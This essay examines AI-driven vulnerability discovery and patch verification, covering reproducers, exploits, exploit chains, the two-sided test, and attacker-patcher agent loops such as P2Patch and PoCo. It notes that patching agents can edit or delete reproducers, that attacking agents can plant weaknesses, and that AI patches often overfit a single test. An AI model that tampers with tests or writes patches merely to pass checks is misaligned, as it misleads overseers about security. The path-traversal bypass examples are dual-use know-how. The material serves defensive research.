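# Exploits, patch verification and the offence-defence balance in AI vulnerability discovery

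## Flaws, exploits and patches: the terms and the question

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a defect in a program that lets someone break a security rule the program should enforce, such as the rule that a stranger cannot read another person's files. An exploit is an attack that uses a flaw, and a patch is a change to the program meant to remove it. Finding flaws used to be slow work done by a few specialists. Since about 2024, AI systems built on large language models have done more and more of this work, and the number of known flaws has jumped. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted 89,749 newly published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, against 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The year's total had passed 100,000 by 13 November, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler,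 2026). It is unclear how much of the increase comes from AI, because most records do not name the tool that found the flaw.

Many of the systems that find flaws can also write exploits. Defenders may need this ability, particularly to check whether a patch works. Whether they do affects who should have access to it, and also the offence-defence balance, meaning how much defenders must spend to hold off a given amount of spending by attackers.

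### The life of one flaw

Suppose a picture viewer opens files that store the length of a caption, followed by the caption itself. The viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory for the caption and copies in as many bytes as the stored length specifies, without checking that they fit. This works with ordinary files, but anyone can make a file whose stored length is 500. The viewer will then write 436 bytes past the end of the space it set aside, over whatever the program keeps next to it. Programmers call this an out-of-bounds write. It breaks the rule that opening a picture should not let the picture's maker change the viewer's memory.

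The viewer is invented, but real software still contains this kind of mistake. Anthropic (2026), the AI developer, lists two very similar flaws among those that its Claude models found in the office suite LibreOffice. In one, the key-length field of an encrypted PDF causes the program to write outside the space for the key. In the other, the program uses a length value without checking it while extracting data from a PDF.

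CERT/CC coordinates vulnerability reports between finders and software makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the life of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment.

A static analysis tool, or scanner, could find the caption flaw by examining the code without running it. It might flag the copying step because the size of the copy comes from the file and the code doesn't check it first. A fuzzer could also find the flaw by feeding the viewer huge numbers of test files and watching for crashes. Some fuzzers make small changes to valid files, and eventually one of those changes raises the stored length. Others build files from a formal description of the format. These take more time and expertise to set up, but their files get past the viewer's early checks and into code that random changes rarely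 reach.

Fuzzing alone can miss the flaw even when it produces the right file, because an overrun of a few bytes may land on memory that the viewer is not using and have no visible effect. Developers therefore often fuzz a build of the program that includes a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors at run time. AddressSanitizer, which is included in the Clang compiler, stops the program at the first out-of-bounds access, even one that would not have caused a crash. According to Clang's documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, the tool typically halves a program's speed, does not belong in software shipped to users, and gives no false alarms. An automatic check that decides whether a test passed is called an oracle, and AddressSanitizer is a good one for memory errors. It cannot detect a web shop showing one customer another customer's orders, because no memory error occurs.

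The file with the stored length of 500 is a reproducer, an input or script that triggers the flaw in a running program. The one for the caption flaw takes minutes to make. Making one from only a short public description can take far longer, because someone must set up the right version of the software and work out which input reaches the faulty code. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026) attributes the shortage of usable reproducers to the expertise and time this work demands.

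The finder now reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, the person or company responsible for the code. By custom, the maintainer gets a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. Lbath and colleagues point out that this custom rests on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

The maintainer then triages the report, deciding whether it is real and how urgent it is. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw, so that different parties know they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) govern the organisations that assign these numbers. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity from 0 to 10, with "high" starting at 7.0 and "critical" at 9.0. The base score reflects properties of the flaw,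 such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that the score is not a measure of risk. If hardly anyone uses the picture viewer, a flaw in it could score 9 and still put few people at risk.

Assessors also differ over severity. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), which describes a study by the security company Tuskira, reports that Anthropic and outside reviewers gave the same rating in well over half of cases and almost always differed by at most one level. The AI model's severity ratings tended to be higher than the maintainers'.

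The patch for the viewer could be one line that rejects any file whose stored length is larger than 64. Patch verification means establishing that the change removes the flaw and leaves intended behaviour intact. The maintainer might open the reproducer in the patched viewer, with the sanitizer on, and see that the error has gone. The maintainer would also run the regression tests, which cover earlier bugs and things that ought to keep working. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021) recommends keeping such tests, because a test case that once revealed a bug can later show that it is gone. The maintainer would therefore add the file with the stored length of 500 to the regression tests. In CERT/CC's division of labour, the vendor prepares the patch and the reporter confirms the fix.

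A patch can pass both checks and still be an incomplete fix, which blocks the reported attack but leaves a bypass open. For example, the viewer might read captions again when it makes thumbnails, using separate code that contains the same mistake.

Releasing a patch protects only those who install it. Security people call a flaw with no patch available a zero-day, and one whose patch is public but not installed everywhere an n-day. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that in large organisations a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Some of that delay is deliberate, because a patch can cause problems of its own. For example, a stricter length check may reject files that customers have opened for years. Help Net Security gives two to six weeks as the usual testing time for ordinary software packages, and longer for embedded or regulated ones. In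 November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, within about a week, and Hendrix and Faler noted the suggestion that the rush to patch was causing failures.

### The ladder of evidence

At several points in this process, someone has to decide how much to believe about the flaw. The evidence can be a warning, a reproducer, a working exploit or an exploit chain, and each usually takes more work to produce than the one before.

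A scanner warning shows that the code matches a pattern that is often dangerous, but not whether any input can trigger the danger. If another part of the viewer already rejects every file with a caption longer than 64 bytes, the copying step is untidy but harmless. Black and colleagues write that almost all such tools produce some false positives, and that a tool usually cannot determine whether a weakness is an actual vulnerability or whether something else in the application compensates for it. An AI model's untested opinion that a function looks unsafe provides the same level of evidence as a scanner warning.

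A reproducer largely removes doubt that the fault exists, because it shows that at least one input triggers it in at least one version and configuration of the program. Some doubt can remain if the test ran outside the complete program. Fuzzers often deliver their inputs through a harness, a small program that calls one component directly, and an input that breaks the caption reader in isolation may never reach it in the complete viewer. A reproducer also does not show what an attacker could gain, since the overrun may only make the viewer close or may give the attacker control of it. One file does not show how many other routes lead to the same mistake.

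A working exploit turns the flaw into something useful to an attacker. In the viewer, this would be a file whose surplus 436 bytes overwrite the right parts of memory with the right values, so that the viewer runs the attacker's code. How much more work this takes than a reproducer depends on the kind of flaw. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that exploits for simple web flaws often take only a few lines, so showing the flaw is nearly the same as exploiting it. Memory flaws are harder to exploit because the attacker must control how the program lays out its data and get past protections such as address space layout randomization, which places parts of the program at unpredictable addresses. These protections act at run time and do not appear in the faulty code.

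Exploits for well-defended software remain hard to develop, even for very capable models. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic benchmark of browser-engine flaws on which the restricted model Claude Mythos Preview developed complete exploits in 14% of attempts and GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, did so in 12%. A working exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous in the setting where the exploit ran, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the flaw is safe, because a more skilled attacker may succeed.

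An exploit chain combines several exploits to reach a goal that none reaches alone. Many programs that open untrusted files run inside a sandbox, which cuts them off from the rest of the computer. An attacker who controls the sandboxed viewer would need a second flaw, perhaps in the operating system, to get out and take over the machine. Anthropic's list includes flaws in the Linux kernel that give an ordinary user greater privileges, and a flaw of this kind could serve as the second link. A complete chain shows that the layers of defence fail together on a particular system. It adds little to what the exploit already revealed about the caption code and does not show whether other chains exist.

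Writers on the subject do not distinguish clearly between these terms. Lbath and colleagues define a "proof of vulnerability" as an input or procedure that shows a flaw to be real, and give a working exploit as an example. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* uses "proof-of-concept exploits" to mean programs that are judged by whether they trigger the flaw. A reader cannot tell from either phrase alone whether the author has a file that crashes a program or one that takes control of it.

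### What AI agents now do

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly acts through tools, looks at the result and decides what to do next. According to IBM, an agent looking for flaws reads the source code, guesses where outside data reaches a sensitive operation without a check, writes a test input, runs it in an isolated environment and revises the guess. Agents also write harnesses, run fuzzers and sort the crashes. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues used one such iterative workflow on Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, device firmware and web applications (*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, 2026).

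Lbath and colleagues conclude that by November 2026 agents had discovered, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human intervention, and had checked their own patches. The evidence is weakest for the checking, and most of that evidence comes from the systems' developers.

Anthropic's public records give a rough idea of the volume at each step. By 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes or hypotheses before any triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without that outside review, and had patched 629 that Anthropic knew of. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches.

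### Four claims in one slogan

If trustworthy fixes are now scarce, it matters what a person or an AI system needs in order to check one. A common answer is that defenders must be able to attack. CSET argues more carefully that exploitation, though people think of it as something only attackers do, helps defenders prove that a fix works and may be especially important for checking AI-written patches. The argument became public in 2026, in a dispute over which defenders may use AI models to write exploits.

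The slogan runs together four claims, which need separate tests. To verify a patch, one needs:

1. **a reproducer**, such as the picture file with the stored length of 500;
2. **a working exploit**, such as a picture file that makes the viewer run an attacker's code;
3. **an exploit chain**, such as that file together with a second exploit that gets out of the sandbox and takes over the computer;
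4. **the general skill of attacking**, meaning the ability of a person or an AI model to devise new attacks, whether or not anyone already has an attack on this flaw.

One party can make a reproducer, an exploit or a chain and give it to another to use. The maintainer of the picture viewer could receive any of them from the finder and run it against the patched program without knowing how to write one. The skill of attacking can't be handed over in this way, so claim (4) bears most directly on access to AI models. If claim (4) is true, a company that withholds this skill from its users also withholds part of what they need to check a fix. If only claim (1) is true, defenders could check fixes with a model that makes reproducers but not exploits or chains.

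The meaning of "needs" also matters. It may mean that verification is impossible without an exploit, or only that it is easier or more convincing with one. CSET's version is that exploits are useful, while the slogan is that they are necessary. A case in which an exploit exposed a bad patch supports only the weaker reading, unless nothing short of an exploit would have exposed it.

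## What it takes to show that a patch works

Testing the four claims requires a definition of a working patch. A patch is correct if it meets two conditions:

1. For every input, the patched program keeps the security rule that the flaw broke.
2. For every legitimate input, the patched program behaves as the original program did.

Formally, let P be the original program, P′ the patched one, X the set of all inputs and L the legitimate inputs among them. With ∀ meaning "for every", the patch is correct if and only if

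(∀x ∈ X: P′ keeps the rule on x) and (∀x ∈ L: P′(x) = P(x)).

In the picture viewer, the rule could be that the program never writes caption bytes outside the space set aside for them. Under a broader rule, such as "no memory errors anywhere", the patch would fail if there were unrelated bugs in, say, the printing code. But a patch is correct only relative to a rule that someone has thought to state, and that rule can leave out something that matters. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of an image cropper that Google added to Android in 2018. It marked part of a picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so a user who cropped out a card number and shared the picture still gave the number away. Researchers found this in 2023.

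A patch must block the attack and keep the program working, and it is easy to do one without the other. A picture viewer that refuses to open any picture will never overrun its memory, while an unpatched viewer works as before but is still vulnerable. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), which compares tools that adapt fixes to other versions of a program, therefore counts blocked attacks and passed tests separately. Even a patch that succeeds on both counts may be faulty. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it compiles, stops the reproducer and passes the available tests, but *PatchIsland* (2026) warns that such a patch may merely have removed an important function.

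*DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes an incorrect patch for OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. The flawed code turned a name into a number and used it as a position in a table, without checking that the table was long enough. The patch reversed a condition and so rejected every valid name, which stopped the crash by accident. It compiled and passed the project's tests, none of which checked the behaviour it had changed.

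The second condition also requires deciding which inputs are legitimate, and few programs come with a list. Sarker and Lahiri use the old program as the reference. If it handled an input without a crash or a sanitizer error, the patched program should handle that input the same way. They tested this on 251 deliberately altered, incorrect patches and 134 correct ones. Running extra inputs through the patched program and looking only for new crashes or failed builds exposed 6% of the incorrect patches. Comparing its behaviour with the old program's exposed 64%. The comparison also flagged 18% of the correct patches, in part because developers sometimes change behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC fix, for example, the developers also made the program stop at an error it had previously ignored. Old behaviour is good evidence of what a program should do, but a maintainer still has to judge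 the differences.

### One counterexample is enough

Both conditions are claims about every input in a set, and the sets are too large to test in full. For example, there are 256⁶⁴, or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible captions of exactly 64 bytes. Showing that a patch is wrong takes only one input that breaks the rule, or one legitimate input that the program now handles differently.

An exploit tests a patch against only one attack. If the exploit still works through the same flaw after the patch, the patch is wrong. If it fails, the patch stops that attack, but others may still work. An exploit alone therefore can't show that a patch is correct. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues more generally that observation can show that a system is insecure but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure.

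Böhme compares this with Karl Popper's account of science, in which theories improve because people look for evidence against them. He recommends that defenders look for a flaw their tools missed, fix both the software and the tool, and repeat. On this view, a failed attack counts in the software's favour if it was a serious attempt, just as surviving a hard test counts in a theory's favour.

Passing more kinds of test still doesn't prove that a patch works. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) considers three common checks: replaying the original attack, running the project's tests, and trying variants of the attack made by a fuzzer. It calls these checks "complete but not sound", meaning that a good patch will pass but a bad one may pass too. The paper's own repair agent, Kumushi, and OpenAI's Codex did about equally well on all three. Experts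 compared the two tools' patches for 144 flaws for which both had produced a plausible patch, without knowing which tool had written which. They preferred Kumushi's in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged the other 37 equal. An expert's preference is weaker evidence than a working attack, because experts can be wrong about the cause of a flaw. Still, the result suggests that patches can differ in ways that none of the three checks detects.

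### The two-sided test

Rerunning the reproducer on the patched program is a weak test by itself, according to Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, because a reproducer can stop working for reasons that have nothing to do with a repair. Their two-sided test has three steps:

1. Run the reproducer on the original program, where it must work.
2. Apply the patch and run it again. It must now fail.
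3. Revert the patch and run it once more. It must work again.

Step 3 shows that the test could still detect the flaw. If the reproducer failed in step 2 because a test server had stopped or a file had gone missing, it would also fail in step 3, and the tester would know not to trust the result of step 2.

Wu and colleagues also want the test to catch patches that stop the program from compiling. Step 3 alone would pass such a patch, because reverting it lets the program compile and the reproducer work again. The tester also has to record whether the reproducer ran in step 2. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three results instead of two. "Reproduced" means that the attack ran and had its harmful effect, and "blocked" means that it ran without that effect. "Inconclusive" covers timeouts, failed builds, missing harnesses and anything else that prevented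 a proper test. Counting these failures as blocked would make a broken setup look like a successful fix, while counting them as reproduced would falsely report a flaw whenever the tools failed.

For the picture viewer, the results would look like this:

| What happened | Before the patch | With the patch | Patch reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is a complete fix | reproduced | blocked | reproduced |
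| The test machine fails partway and stays broken | reproduced | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| The patch breaks the build | reproduced | inconclusive | reproduced |
| The patch makes the viewer reject every picture | reproduced | blocked | reproduced |
| The patch is incomplete and misses the thumbnail code | reproduced | blocked | reproduced |

The test now detects a broken machine or build, but it does not distinguish a complete fix from an incomplete one, or from a patch that makes the viewer useless.

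These precautions matter more when AI agents do the work, because an agent that must make a test fail or pass can tamper with the test. Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system in which one agent attacks and another patches. If the patching agent edits or deletes a reproducer, the system restores it. The system also undoes any change the attacking agent makes to the product's own code, since that agent could otherwise create the weakness it claims to find.

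Wu and colleagues at IBM Research tried the two-sided test on 23 findings for which their system had a reproducer. The system wrote a patch for each finding, and all 23 passed. The median patch changed eight lines.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 11 of the findings came from independent software, OpenAI's Python library. The others came from two training exercises, one of them internal to IBM. The paper's table of real-world scans lists no findings in the OpenAI library that are backed by evidence from a running program, which is hard to reconcile with 11 working reproducers. The AI agent copied out the test results itself, and the researchers did not rerun the tests. They say the trial does not show whether the patches are complete, whether they break anything else, or whether maintainers would accept them.

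There is also a more general reason to expect a high score. The system had evidence from the reproducer when it wrote each patch, then used the same reproducer to judge the patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the oracle-reuse problem. A pass shows only that the patch works against that reproducer.

### Using the patch to test the exploit

A correct patch also provides a way to check an alleged exploit. The patch blocks every attack on the flaw, so an alleged exploit that still works on the patched program probably doesn't exploit that flaw. *PoCo* (Andersson, Hobbelhagen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to check exploits written by AI.

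PoCo is an agent that writes exploits for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Developers can't alter a contract once it is in place, so they commonly pay outside auditors to examine it first. PoCo takes an auditor's written description of a flaw and produces an exploit in the form of an executable test. The test carries out the attack and then checks whether it succeeded, for example by confirming that the attacker now holds someone else's funds.

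The researchers collected 23 real flaws for which the developers' patches were available and ran PoCo once on each flaw with each of three models from 2025. Of the 69 attempts, 50 produced a test that compiled and passed on the vulnerable contract. The researchers then ran these 50 on the patched contracts:

- 32 no longer passed, which counted as evidence that they attacked the right flaw.
- 12 still passed, so the researchers classed them as incorrect.
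- 6 gave no result, because the patch had changed the inputs that a function expected and the test no longer compiled. The researchers checked these by hand and judged them correct.

All 12 incorrect exploits had met their own success criteria. In one, which concerned a rounding error, the test did the faulty arithmetic itself without using the contract's logic, so it passed whether or not the contract was fixed.

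Andersson and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this method. If the developers' patch is incomplete, a genuine exploit may get past it and be counted as incorrect. A patch can also block a faulty exploit by coincidence, which makes the exploit look genuine. For example, if an attack needs two steps and a faulty exploit performs only the first, a patch that removes the first step will still stop it. The researchers compared some of the exploits with ones written by auditors and found neither problem, but they don't offer this as a guarantee.

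An exploit and a patch can check each other if they come from different sources. PoCo wrote its exploits without seeing the patches, and the developers wrote the patches independently, in some cases years before PoCo existed. If one agent writes both, it can misunderstand the flaw and produce an exploit and a patch that match each other but miss the real problem.

### What it is worth to survive an attack

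A failed attack cannot prove that a patch is complete, so we need to work out how much it should raise our confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patches are incomplete. An attacker working for the defence searches each patch for a bypass and finds one in 70% of the incomplete patches. A complete patch has no bypass, so the search raises no false alarms.

Out of 100 patches, 60 are complete, and all of them survive the search. Of the 40 incomplete ones, the search catches 28 and misses 12. That leaves 72 accepted patches, 12 of which are incomplete, so the search reduces the probability that an accepted patch is incomplete from 40% to about 17%.

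If p is the share of incomplete patches and s the share of those that the search catches, the general formula is

P(incomplete | survived) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

With p fixed at 40%, a stronger attacker changes the result as follows:

| Share of incomplete patches caught | Incomplete patches missed, per 100 patches | Chance that a survivor is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 25% |
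| 70% | 12 | 17% |
| 90% | 4 | 6% |
| 95% | 2 | 3% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 0.7% |

Raising the search's success rate from 70% to 90% catches eight more bad patches per hundred and cuts the remaining risk by almost two thirds. Better patches help just as much. If only 10% of patches were incomplete, a 70% search would leave a risk of 3%, the same as a 95% search leaves when 40% are incomplete. A defender with a limited budget might do better to spend it on the patch writer than on the attacker.

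A second run of the same AI model adds less than an independent search would, because both runs tend to miss the same things. Two independent searches that each catch 70% would together catch 91%, and two runs of one model would catch less than that. If the model lacks the information that thumbnails have their own caption code, it may miss the bypass every time. A different model, or a person, may add more than another run.

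Real figures suggest that the example is plausible. An attacking agent built by Iranmanesh and colleagues found a bypass in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the first exploit. Their system then repaired the patches and attacked them again, for up to four rounds. Even then, 22 of the 98 patches it finally accepted failed to stop at least one attack from a hidden set. People had written these attacks separately, and the official fix blocks them.

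The same researchers repeated the experiment with four AI models and found bypasses in 31% to 47% of runs. Each model attacked patches that it had written itself, so a high rate could mean either that the model is good at attacking or that it is poor at patching.

It is hard to measure s, the share of incomplete patches that a search catches, because the tester would already need to know which patches are incomplete, and the search is run to find that out. A tester can estimate s on old patches that later turned out to be incomplete, or on patches with planted mistakes. These estimates may not hold for new patches, whose remaining bypasses may be harder to find.

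### The success-signal argument

In *The verification asymmetry*, Saghir argues that AI should improve faster at attacking than at defending, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender must cover every threat. Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Attacks are easy to score because an exploit either works or fails. Saghir argues that defence has no such score, since when a defensive agent reports that all is clear, a correct report and a missed attack look the same at the time.

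The logical part of this argument is right, and it explains why claims that a system is secure deserve more suspicion than claims that it is broken. The all-clear is a good example, but it concerns monitoring a network for intruders, and some other defensive work has better signals. A patch writer learns within minutes whether the reproducer still works and whether the regression tests pass. These signals are incomplete, and a model trained on them could learn to write patches that only satisfy the tests, but they are still much better than no signal.

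Attackers don't always have clear evidence of success either. The PoCo study showed that an exploit can pass its own test and still miss the flaw. An attacker who steals real money knows the exploit worked, but a model in training usually relies on a test that someone wrote, and it can pass a bad test without attacking anything. A mathematical proof can also sometimes establish a universal claim under stated assumptions, so Saghir goes too far in saying that nobody can check one.

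Defenders can also run an attacking agent against their own patch, and each successful attack gives them a definite failure to repair. In the system of Iranmanesh and colleagues, every confirmed bypass becomes a permanent requirement, and the final patch must block all of them. Testing whether a particular attacker can get past a patch takes less work than establishing that the patch is complete, and a patching agent can learn from the result.

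Saghir accepts that this helps but gives five reasons why it doesn't close the gap. Some apply less to patches than to whole networks. For example, a simulated network leaves out much of the real one, whereas a patch tester can usually run the actual program. One reason that applies fully to patches is that the defender learns only about attacks that the attacking agent can produce. The defender then has to work out whether the attacker is good enough, which brings back the problem of the unknown s. Using the attacker's results as a signal makes defence measurably better, but it can't show that the defence is complete.

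The argument suggests that attackers get clearer feedback on whether an exploit works than defenders get on whether a patch works. Defenders with access to a capable attacker can use much of that feedback to test their patches. How much they lose without such an attacker depends on which flaws in the patches other methods would catch.

### Which claims logic settles

Case studies alone cannot refute the slogan that defenders must be able to attack. Herley shows that claims about what is necessary for security are unfalsifiable. Refuting one by observation would require a secure system without the supposed necessity, but no observation can establish that a system is secure. The claim that nobody can verify a patch without an exploit is much the same. A logical argument can go further because it can start from the definition of a correct patch.

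Claim (2), that verification needs a working exploit, is false because a patch fails as soon as one input breaks the rule it is meant to enforce, whether or not an attacker could gain anything from that input. A reproducer is therefore enough to show that a patch can be bypassed. If the patched viewer writes one byte outside the caption space, the patch is wrong, even if nobody can use that byte to run code. An exploit may still be useful when the tester has no oracle that detects the violation directly, because the exploit's effects are easier to see.

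Claim (3), that verification needs an exploit chain, fails for the same reason. A chain is also an unreliable test because it depends on several flaws, and fixing a different one can stop it working. If the operating system's maker fixes the sandbox flaw, the chain against the picture viewer will fail even if the viewer's own patch does nothing.

Claim (1) is true of tests but not of verification in general. Any test that runs the program to check whether the flaw is gone needs an input that triggers the flaw, but a proof about the code doesn't need one.

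The remaining claim, (4), concerns the skill of attacking. A proof would make this skill unnecessary too, but most patches come without one. Someone then has to search for inputs that the patch missed, which may take an attacker's skill even though the search need only produce a reproducer. How often it takes that skill is an empirical question. The answer depends on how many patches are incomplete and how many of their bypasses a fuzzer or a careful reviewer would find anyway.

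## Patches that stop the known exploit and leave the flaw

In 2016 the developers of plexus-utils, a library used throughout the Maven build system for Java, fixed a flaw in the code that unpacks archives. An archive such as a zip file stores a name for each file inside it, and the library joined that name to the path of the folder it was unpacking into. In a path, two dots mean the folder above, so a file named `../escape.txt` would land outside the folder. This flaw, called path traversal, let anyone who could get a victim to unpack an archive write files outside the folder the victim had chosen.

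The fix worked out the full path of each file and rejected the file unless its path started with the path of the unpacking folder. Iranmanesh and colleagues show that this was incomplete because the check compared the paths character by character instead of folder by folder. If the unpacking folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the library rejects a file named `../escape.txt`, which would land at `/tmp/x/escape.txt`. But it accepts a file named `../target_EVIL/f`, which would land in a different folder, at `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, because that path also starts with the characters `/tmp/x/target`.

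The second fix came in 2025, more than nine years later. It checks whether each path starts with the folder's path plus a closing slash, which `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` does not. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), the gap's own entry in the CVE list, warns that an attacker could use it to run code. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-67030* (2026).

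If a tester had rerun the original archive in 2016, the library would have rejected it and the two-sided test would have passed. Exposing the gap required a second archive containing a different file name, but not a working exploit, because a file in the wrong folder already breaks the rule.

### Attacking each new patch

Iranmanesh and colleagues built P2Patch, which pairs an attacking agent with a patching agent to search for gaps like this before a patch goes out. It starts from a description of a known flaw, which gives the type of weakness and the suspected places in the code. The agents don't receive the CVE number, the official fix or any published attack, and they have no web access.

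The attacking agent first makes a reproducer that works on the vulnerable program, and the patching agent changes the code to block it. The two agents take turns for up to four rounds, and the patch must block every bypass confirmed so far. The cycle ends early if the attacking agent produces no bypass. Two human reviewers then examine the patch without knowing which model or version of the system wrote it.

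The researchers tried this on 101 known flaws, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++. Many of the Java flaws are path traversals or injections, which let an attacker slip commands or scripts into a program's input. Most of the C and C++ flaws are memory errors. To score the final patches, people wrote 390 attacks that neither agent saw. Of these, 324 work on the vulnerable program but fail against the official fix. The other 66, which cover 40 of the 101 flaws, still work after the official fix.

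The attacking agent bypassed the first patch in 41% of runs, and further repairs did not make the patches noticeably harder to bypass. The agent succeeded in 37% of second rounds, 53% of third rounds and 50% of fourth rounds. Only 15 runs reached the third round and 8 the fourth, so the rates for those rounds are rough. These runs may also have involved the hardest flaws, since their patches had already failed more than once.

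Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on how often the agent found a truly different attack. The system rejects a command that repeats an earlier one but doesn't check whether a new attack differs in substance, so some bypasses may use the same route with the input written differently. Each bypass still worked on the patched program, and a patch is incomplete if a rewritten version of the same attack can get past it.

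### How much the attacks improved the patches

P2Patch and the baseline both used the coding agent Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The baseline received the same description of the flaw as P2Patch, but it wrote a single patch without a reproducer and without attacking the result. An intermediate version had a reproducer but didn't attack its patch. The table shows the average share of held-out attacks that each version blocked. A flaw for which a version produced no acceptable patch scored zero.

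| Version | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix misses |
|---|---|---|
| One patch, no reproducer | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| With a reproducer | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| With a reproducer and attacks on each patch (P2Patch) | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from attacking the patches. Those gains are probably not due to chance (p = 0.002 and p = 0.016), but the gains from the reproducer alone are small enough that they could be (p = 0.29 and p = 0.50). The attacks never lowered a patch's score. Of the attacks that official fixes miss, the patches blocked about ten percentage points more after the first round, about three more after each of the second and third, and no more after the fourth.

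On the attacks that the official fix blocks, P2Patch scored higher than the baseline for 17 of the 101 flaws, the same for 81 and lower for 3. In two of those three cases, it scored zero because it had failed to make a working reproducer or had produced a patch that the reviewers rejected.

P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the baseline. The study did not test other ways to spend the difference, such as fuzzing the patch or asking a second agent to review it, so it shows that attacking patches helps, but not that it is the best use of the extra money.

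The results also depended on the model. With GLM 5.2, P2Patch blocked 92.1% of the attacks that official fixes block and 79.5% of those that official fixes miss. With GPT-5.6-luna, the reviewers rejected 26 finished patches that had passed the system's automatic checks, so blocking the attacks was evidently not enough to make a patch acceptable.

The researchers list other limits. The held-out attacks include only those that people thought of, so a patch that blocks all of them may still have a gap. The models may also have seen the official fixes in training, which could raise every score but is less likely to explain the difference between versions that use the same model.

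### Why a reproducer can mislead

A patch overfits a reproducer when it blocks that input without fixing the underlying flaw. An agent with a reproducer can therefore write a worse patch than an agent without one. This happened with a path traversal flaw in hutool, another Java library and the third case where P2Patch scored below the baseline. The baseline agent, working only from the description, blocked four of the five held-out attacks that the official fix blocks. P2Patch's patching agent repaired only the route its reproducer used, and blocked one of the five. The attacking agent then failed to find a bypass, so nothing prompted the patching agent to widen its repair.

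Memory errors are tempting to patch in the wrong place, because the program often crashes far from the mistake. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. In one situation the compiler miscounts and leaves 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treats an ordinary value as a list and reads memory it shouldn't.

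The developers corrected the count in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where mruby crashed, that the value was a list. This stopped the reproducer, which assigned to part of a string. Assigning to part of an array still caused the error, because it used code that the agent had not changed. If the first argument happened to be a list, the new check passed and mruby continued with the wrong arguments, without a crash to warn the user.

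AI agents often seem to patch the code where a program crashes instead of fixing the underlying flaw. On an existing benchmark of 300 flaws, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks when the only test was the original reproducer. Shen and colleagues found that 81% of its patches changed a function on the crash stack, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed. For 92 of the flaws, the developers had made their repair outside the crash stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for those flaws changed a function on it and still passed.

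Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured what an agent gains from seeing the reproducer. They gave 62 flaws in Go programs to Claude Sonnet 4.0, once with a reproducer in readable source code and once without. With the reproducer, the share of patches that stopped it rose from 69% to 95%. They also ran the tests that the projects' developers had added when they fixed the flaws, and the share of patches that passed rose only from 42% to 48%. Most of the additional patches that stopped the reproducer therefore still failed the developers' tests.

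A system that accepts patches because they stop one crashing input can therefore look far more successful than it is. LoopRepair, an earlier repair system, accepts patches this way. Iranmanesh and colleagues ran it on 40 of their C and C++ flaws, and it reported a patch for 30. They could evaluate 29 of those patches against the held-out attacks that the official fixes block. Ten patches blocked every attack, six blocked some and thirteen blocked none.

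### Other checks that patches fail

Several other studies from 2026 took patches that had stopped the original reproducer and tested them more strictly.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the code around it so that an agent couldn't simply recall the published fix. They then ran two kinds of fuzzer on the vulnerable program for ten minutes each to collect more inputs that triggered the same flaw. One fuzzer started from the original reproducer and stayed close to its path through the program. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with 4 for the more general fuzzer.

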